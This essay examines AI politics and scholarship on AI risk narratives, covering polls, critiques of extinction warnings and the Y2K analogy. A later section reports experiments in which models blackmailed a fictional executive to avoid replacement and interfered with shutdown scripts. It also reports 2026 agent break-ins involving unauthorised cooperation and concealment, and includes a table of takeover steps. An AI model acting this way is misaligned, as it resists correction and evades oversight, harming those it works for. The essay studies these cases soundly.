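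AI has become much more prominent among politicians, but it isn't clear that it has among voters. An October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, was titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A voter can hold that opinion and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. The survey that the AI Futures Project had picked to measure public attention still showed no rise in August, and Americans in the research by Trippenbach and colleagues ranked AI below war and unemployment.

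The AP-NORC poll also found that 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections. This finding doesn't show whether they considered AI itself a political issue.

Influential people are sharply divided, but not along party lines. SB 1047's author and the governor who vetoed it are both Democrats. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the later bill had two Democratic sponsors and that the state senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8. In The Nation, a left-wing magazine, Futrelle's editors summed up his advice as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". The same month, Lennard told The Intercept's readers, who are also mostly on the left, that such fears were a distraction. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, wants superintelligence banned, while Trump resists limits on the industry.

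If most adults think AI is developing too fast, the public may be less polarised than the people who speak for it. The main division may be between voters and the government rather than between two halves of the electorate. That division could disappear if the parties take opposite sides, as they may once Democrats in Congress start sending Trump bills he dislikes.

### Do the stories leave room for democracy?

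Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think the public is losing influence over AI even though the subject attracts a great deal of argument. They borrow the German historian Reinhart Koselleck's idea that some political words both describe a future and mobilise people to bring it about. They wanted to know what kind of politics "artificial intelligence" mobilises people towards.

The researchers chose 31 texts that had attracted wide attention, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote 13, "catastrophists" wrote 10, critics of both wrote five, and the other three presented several views. The researchers read each text closely for recurring themes, compared its claims with technical research where they could, and asked what its language implied for democratic decisions. They found four themes.

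The first is about human beings. Writers compare machine intelligence with human intelligence and treat AI as something that happens to "humanity". Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that people are not all in the same position. For example, most of the workers who label data for AI systems are in poorer countries, and most of the profits go to richer ones. To organise politically, people need to know who is on their side and what they want. Talk of a single humanity makes this harder because it suggests that everyone has the same interests.

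The second theme is who acts. The stories present AI as a force that escapes control and humans as reacting to it. The political theorist Lucia Rafanelli gives the example of a woman who loses a job because a "sexist" system rejects her application. The people who wrote the program and the people who chose to use it have power over her, but if everyone blames the system, she can't hold any of them to account. And if politicians only react to AI, the companies that build it have already set the agenda.

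The third is economic. Enthusiasts treat competition as the natural way to develop AI, while catastrophists want rules mainly to prevent extinction, so questions about wages and ownership get less attention. In 2023, Musk told the British prime minister that a time would come when nobody needed a job. That prediction made careful research on which jobs were at risk seem less interesting.

The last theme, time, matters most to the study's conclusion. Almost everyone in the sample thinks AI is accelerating and that somebody must act at once. Even the critics wrote that it was "indeed time to act", though against exploitation. Democracy is slow because people have to hear one another out and be able to change their minds. In an emergency, people are more likely to defer to whoever seems best able to respond, and with AI that tends to mean the companies that make it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues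 conclude that these ways of talking make AI a political issue while taking decisions about it out of politics. They want the public to help decide what the problem is before anyone settles on a solution.

#### How well the argument has aged

Later events have weakened their technical evidence. They cited GPT-4's poor results on programming problems published after its training to show that claims of rapid progress were exaggerated, and argued that AI systems were far from acting as agents. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 organised themselves. Writers who said in 2023 that AI was advancing quickly now look more right than wrong.

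This doesn't refute the political argument, because citizens can be excluded from decisions even when an emergency is real. The June order illustrates Garibay-Petersen and colleagues' argument very well. A few officials decided, without explanation, which models Americans could use, and AI companies were the only outsiders with an obvious part in the process. But the order fits the story of a national race at least as well as it fits fears of extinction, so it is weak evidence against the catastrophists in particular.

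Their argument is less convincing about calls for a pause. People who ask for a pause want to hurry one decision so that everyone has more time for the others. The pause requested in the 2023 letter would have given legislatures at least six more months. A permanent ban would settle the largest question for future voters too, but a later Congress could repeal the Sanders and Casar bill, while no one could regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped it.

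A study of 31 texts also can't show how the texts affected people. Later events suggest that alarming stories can bring people into politics as well as keep them out. "Humanity" worked fairly well as a rallying cry for the very different people who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. A lot of disagreement has also gone through ordinary procedures. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which different groups disagreed about what AI was and how far the law should steer it. Industry groups such as TechNet objected to SB 53 in the usual way, by telling a California State Assembly committee that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

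Bareis and Katzenbach's argument needs a similar adjustment. The strategies they studied presented AI as inevitable, but by 2026 members of Congress were proposing to ban one kind of AI. Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute about fifteen months after hosting a summit on AI safety. Governments can evidently change their stories about AI. They may find it harder to give up their investment in it, since none of the governments in this section has proposed to do without AI.

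More people were arguing about AI in 2026 than in 2023, but this did not mean that more people were making the decisions. By early December, the Commerce Department had stopped a model's release, while no subscriber's lawsuit or senator's bill had done so. California's SB 53 is an intermediate case. An elected legislature passed it after public hearings, and it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it exempts their incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of those incidents with the companies' names removed.

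## Can studying a warning show whether it is true?

An engineer who fears losing control of AI could accept that warnings bring in money, create jobs and sometimes help the companies that issue them, but argue that none of this shows whether AI can be controlled. This is the strongest objection to the sociology of expectations.

### Judging a belief by its origin

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because voters would reject her otherwise. Whether the position is right doesn't depend on her motive, or on whether it costs her donations. Likewise, Jacob Coxon left before he received any Anthropic shares, which is evidence that he was sincere but not that AI will kill anyone.

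People commit the fallacy in arguments about AI too. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. The speaker argues that machines cleverer than these men threaten their identity, so the men's warnings aren't objective. Two speakers trace the fear to fiction and culture. Superintelligence could be dangerous even if both explanations are correct.

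How a belief was formed does sometimes bear on whether it is true. Klement points out that someone who sees a cat on a mat in good light is probably right that it is there, because looking is a reliable method. A magic eight ball, a toy that answers questions at random, is unreliable but still gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so finding out that someone relied on it shows only that her belief is unjustified. To conclude that the belief is probably false, you would need to know that it came from a method that is wrong more often than right. Such methods are rare, but one example is a teenager's habit of believing the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

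Exposing a motive removes a reason to believe a warning but doesn't show that the warning is false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then raises her estimate to 10% after hearing an executive's warning. She later learns that he would have said the same thing whatever he knew, because it helps him sell shares. She should return to 5% and go no lower, because his warning was not evidence either way.

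The origins of a belief matter most when there is little other evidence to judge it by. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that the psychology of religious belief would be irrelevant if there were conclusive evidence that God exists, but that it deserves some weight without such evidence. People often offer psychological explanations for Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings, and he also thinks the causes of a belief matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he observes that people who can't evaluate a chess position trust a computer's move because they understand how it searches for one. Most people who hear a forecast of extinction can't evaluate it either, so they have good reason to ask how the forecaster arrived at it.

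### Explaining true and false beliefs alike

STS has a principle, called symmetry, that should protect researchers from the genetic fallacy. It is one of four requirements that the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976 for the sociology of scientific knowledge, as *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* recounts. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, explain true beliefs as well as false ones, use the same types of cause for both (symmetry), and apply all this to sociology itself. Bloor was objecting to scholars who explained successful theories by the evidence and failed ones by their supporters' prejudices.

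A sociologist who follows Bloor can attribute fear of superintelligence to people's friends, funders and favourite novels, but she must also look for the same influences on people who aren't afraid. This stops her from assuming that only the people she disagrees with need explaining, though she can still think that one group has better reasons than the other.

Brown and Michael followed this principle when they explained both hope and doubt about stem cells. Barkett mostly followed it too. He showed how two chief executives made AI seem inevitable, but he didn't claim that their forecasts were wrong.

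Other writers slip into debunking. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls warnings by Nick Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton and others "sociotechnical fictions" because people often present them with the authority of science. It also calls them "wishful worries" that overshadow urgent problems. A scholar can call any story about the future a fiction without judging it, but "wishful" is a judgement, and the fact that someone invokes scientific authority doesn't show that their worry is unfounded.

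Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is harsher, writing of "intellectual charlatanism" and "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". But he also argues that a program designed to pursue one goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This is better criticism because it is about machines, but it doesn't answer Bostrom and MIRI, who argue that a machine would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had.

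In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a church service for someone else's faith, but he insists that the people there are well-meaning experts, not frauds. He rejects their forecasts because he thinks the evidence is flimsy, the systems are brittle, and people mistake more fluent sentences for better reasoning. Later events can count for or against these claims, but not the comparison with church.

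### How 233 search results became 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, tried to judge warnings of existential risk by examining the assumptions behind them. They think nobody can prove or disprove such futures, so readers can only assess how plausible they are.

On 27 September 2024 the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for papers in English that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that used terms such as "rogue AI". They found 233 results, including 45 duplicates. After reading the abstracts of the other 188, they kept 110. They then read these more closely and removed 29 that didn't meet criteria such as having existential risk as a main subject. At least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81. They asked how the papers defined AI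 and linked it to existential risk, how they handled time and probability, and what economic, material and social conditions they considered.

Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor to humans and measured its progress by tests and games such as chess. A considerable share defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that these writers tended to assume machines would acquire minds but did not show how. The writers also moved quickly from AI to AGI, which they seldom defined clearly.

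Probability calculations were very common. Several papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and one argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make writers look like experts and imply that somebody must act. This is a fair warning about false precision, but an official who dismisses a future as implausible is also giving it a low but unstated probability.

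Their criticism of growth models relies heavily on one of the 81 papers, by the philosopher David Thorstad. He disputes the idea that machines will keep improving exponentially or faster until they exceed human intelligence by as much as humans exceed mice. He argues that computer hardware is improving more slowly than it used to, that research is becoming less productive, and that any route to better AI will eventually be limited by shortages and the laws of physics. These are good reasons to doubt unlimited growth, but they don't show that growth will stop before AI becomes dangerous. That could happen well before AI is so far ahead of humans.

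Almost none of the papers discussed who owns the computers, where the chips come from or what governments might do. One exception compared runaway AI to capitalism, in which a "corporate market machine" already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for readers of such forecasts. The table lists some of them, with a note on what a reader could learn from each answer.

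| Subject | Question | What the answer could tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do games and tests serve as proof of progress? | Whether the evidence applies outside the test |
| Speculative assumptions | Does the argument move from AI to AGI, and how? | Whether a step is missing |
| Growth | Is progress linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances? | Whether the date is believable |
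| Surroundings | Does the argument consider economics, materials and politics? | Whether something could slow or stop the process |
| Speaker | Does the writer or their organisation gain from the attention? | How carefully to check the other answers |

Only the last of the five questions is about the forecaster rather than the forecast. Bloor would want the researchers to ask that question about themselves too, since scholars who assess visions of the future get more work when officials distrust those visions.

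They conclude that these futures are more like speculative "wishful worries" than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. The phrase comes from the historian David Brock, who used it for "problems that it would be nice to have". Their findings don't support a conclusion that strong. If 81 papers argue badly for a claim, they give little reason to believe it, but it may still be true. The clearest example is the complaint about consciousness. A chess program beats people without being aware of anything, and an AI system wouldn't need feelings to resist being switched off.

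### Nordmann's "if and then"

Bareis and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of what he called speculative ethics. In *If and Then* (2007), writing about nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings, Nordmann noticed that people would begin with something that might be possible, then treat it as certain and conclude that it demanded attention now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if scientists could ever conquer ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Without the "if", the argument becomes that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed. Marc Andreessen argues in much the same way when he calls deaths from holding back AI "a form of murder".

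Nordmann objects that such arguments depend on credulity and use up scarce ethical concern on futures that may never come. He also thinks the arguments make little sense on their own terms, because people who grew up with a radically new technology would have different values, and we can't judge it on their behalf. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then how to stop it.

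His criticism is a good objection to anyone who concludes "we must act now" from "superintelligence could kill everyone" alone. The argument also needs evidence that someone may soon build such a system and fail to control it. With that evidence, it resembles the argument about global warming.

But judging which futures are incredible also requires a forecast, and Nordmann's own forecasts have held up only in part. He mocked a suggestion, recorded in workshop minutes, that devices letting paralysed people spell out words with their brain activity might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The suggestion was extrapolated from a rise in speed from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. In 2023 researchers in California reported that an implant had let a paralysed woman communicate at 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's guess was therefore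 too early but not absurd. However, the implant decoded her attempts to speak, not her thoughts, so Nordmann's doubts about transmitting thought still stand.

Nordmann also called the prospect of human-level AI by 2050 "incredible", and criticised Bostrom for arguing that people should take it seriously because nobody could rule it out. By November 2026 forecasters were arguing over whether a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. Nordmann was still right that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it. But Bostrom was asking only that people consider the possibility, and even a modest probability can justify that when the stakes are high.

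Enthusiasts also explain away their opponents' objections. Nordmann describes how Bostrom and a co-author attributed much of the opposition to human enhancement to an irrational preference for the way things are. As a test, they proposed that anyone who thinks both raising and lowering human intelligence would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be best. Nordmann considers this a false choice, but a sceptic can answer it more easily than a bare accusation of bias.

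Nordmann's later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, distinguishes preparing for accidents in the world we know from trying to anticipate a different world. Firefighters can train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station because similar things have happened before. Nordmann adds that officials preoccupied with future energy technologies missed fracking, an old idea that was already spreading. By this standard, a company can now prepare for AI agents that break into other firms, while extinction still belongs to an imagined world. But nobody could learn from an earlier extinction, so a rule that requires precedents would never cover it.

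Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

### What the search may have missed

Bareis and colleagues searched only indexed publications because they expected strict standards to produce good arguments. They were disappointed, and suggest that critics of existential risk may be publishing elsewhere. The people who make the best case for existential risk may be publishing elsewhere too. The AI safety field developed largely outside universities, and Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate.

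*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on several of the missing works to explain how AI might cause extinction. These include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI and an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. None appears in the reference list of *AI going rogue?*. That list isn't the same as the full collection of 81 papers, but their absence suggests that the most influential arguments had little part in the review.

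Those arguments begin with how hard it is to say exactly what we want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found he couldn't eat. The next step is MIRI's point that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would resist interference. Critics have to show that one of these steps fails, or that people could intervene in time. Bareis and colleagues do cite one attempt to test the argument, a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found the evidence for power-seeking AI concerning but inconclusive.

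The date of the search also matters. The survey behind the 2061 estimate took place in 2016, and when some of the same researchers repeated it in 2023, the estimate moved to 2047. Papers that passed peer review by September 2024 couldn't include the experiments and accidents of the next two years, and the evidence in *AI going rogue?* was already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

### What has happened since the search

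In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company and had access to its emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case in real use.

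The same year, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, sometimes even when told to allow it. Two Google DeepMind researchers found that the resistance vanished in their tests once they made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. This suggests that much of the behaviour came from confusion and may have had little to do with a desire to survive. A machine that resists shutdown because it is confused could still be dangerous, but clearer instructions might solve that problem.

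The break-ins in the summer of 2026 added evidence from outside the laboratory. Futrelle writes that Meta's agents were also involved, and notes that OpenAI's agents showed no superhuman intelligence. The table compares the public evidence with the steps that a takeover ending in extinction would probably involve.

| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI breaks rules to reach a goal | Seen in experiments and against real companies |
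| Many AI agents cooperate without permission | Seen in the attack on Hugging Face |
| AI tries to hide what it has done | Seen in the same attack, though investigators uncovered it |
| AI resists being switched off | Seen in experiments, with disputed causes |
| AI defeats governments' efforts to stop it | Not seen |
| AI kills most or all people | Not seen |

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with earlier hacks and describing an impression. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, because the remaining steps might be much harder than the earlier ones or might follow quickly as systems improve.

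The incidents do bear on particular arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. In 2026 OpenAI's staff noticed some of the warning signs weeks before the attack but didn't grasp how serious they were. People did regain control, so Schmidt was partly right, but the case counts against relying on anyone to notice in time. It also counts against Salvaggio's view that the machines are too fragile to outwit anyone. It doesn't show that an AI would want to kill people, since the agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored.

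### Did the stories change policy?

Whether a warning is true and whether it changed what governments did are separate questions about evidence. Bareis and colleagues write that the story of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects". They cite Ursula von der Leyen's speech, California's SB 1047 and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, to chair a working group on Europe's code of practice. But the governor vetoed SB 1047, so the bill did not lock in any policy. They also credit Andreessen, among others, with helping to bring the existential risk agenda to Washington, although he counts "existential risk" among his enemies. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to show how stories constrain governments, but mostly showed that stories and policies resemble each other.

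Timing can rule out some claims of influence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the 2023 extinction statement can't have caused the proposal. It might have influenced the rules on "systemic risk" from the most powerful models, which negotiators added in late 2023. But ChatGPT had also appeared after the proposal, and the most powerful models would have needed rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

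When a law follows a warning, the main rival explanation is often that improvements in AI led to both. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the pause letter followed eight days later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* addresses this problem by checking whether each supposed effect of extinction talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Some critics blame extinction talk for feeding such investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed the people who issued warnings. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That connection is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, which holds up well here.

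Researchers can learn more from periods when warnings and events didn't coincide. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, years before anything like ChatGPT. Their warnings reached policy documents but led to no law against superintelligence, which suggests that famous people's warnings weren't enough by themselves. The effects of warnings and events are harder to separate in 2026, because Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill in September, after both the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation.

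Comparing countries would help separate a warning's effect from that of new AI models, which reach many countries at about the same time. Suppose that before 2023, 2% of AI bills in each of two countries dealt with catastrophic risk. Newspapers in one country then cover the extinction statement heavily, while those in the other barely mention it. If the share rises to 12% in the first country and 9% in the second, ChatGPT and other shared causes could explain a rise of seven percentage points in both, and the statement might explain the other three in the first. This estimate would still be uncertain, since newspapers may cover a warning more because politicians are already worried, and stories cross borders.

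Researchers can also trace a phrase into a law by collecting the drafts, finding out when the wording first appeared and who proposed it, and checking whether it changed anyone's duties. Von der Leyen's speech is a weak example, since her proposals didn't depend on the extinction statement. California's SB 53 is more promising because its references to a model "evading the control" of its developer help determine which risks companies must assess. If researchers found that wording in an advocacy group's proposal, and then in a draft by legislators who had met the group, they would have good evidence of influence. Interviews could test whether the legislators would have written the same duty anyway. Governments sometimes let researchers watch this work, as they did when Bucher and colleagues observed committees drafting national strategies.

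### The Year 2000 problem

A warning that changes policy may prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. In the twentieth century, programmers often saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, power stations and hospital equipment could fail when the date changed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

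An example with invented numbers shows why they shouldn't have been so sure. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the warning was right, meaning that serious failures would follow if nobody repaired the computers. Without repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year would have been perhaps 5% if the warning was right and 100% if it was wrong. A quiet New Year should then have lowered the person's 50% estimate to about 5%. But suppose repairs raised the chance of a quiet New Year to 95% even if the warning was right. The same outcome should then have lowered the estimate only to about 49%. Because people heeded the warning, the outcome gave almost no evidence about whether it was right.

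Some computer faults were not fixed before the year 2000. In England, an error connected with the date change led a hospital laboratory to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. However, the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done much less to prepare also had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Those countries, though, often depended less on computers, and they benefited when manufacturers repaired software sold around the world.

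Engineers had better evidence about the Y2K bug before 2000, when they could set a computer's clock forward to the last minute of 1999 and watch what happened. Nobody can run such a test on superintelligence, and experiments on existing AI systems are only a partial substitute. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, people may argue for decades over whether there was ever any danger. The most useful evidence will probably be what researchers recorded about AI systems' behaviour before anyone intervened.
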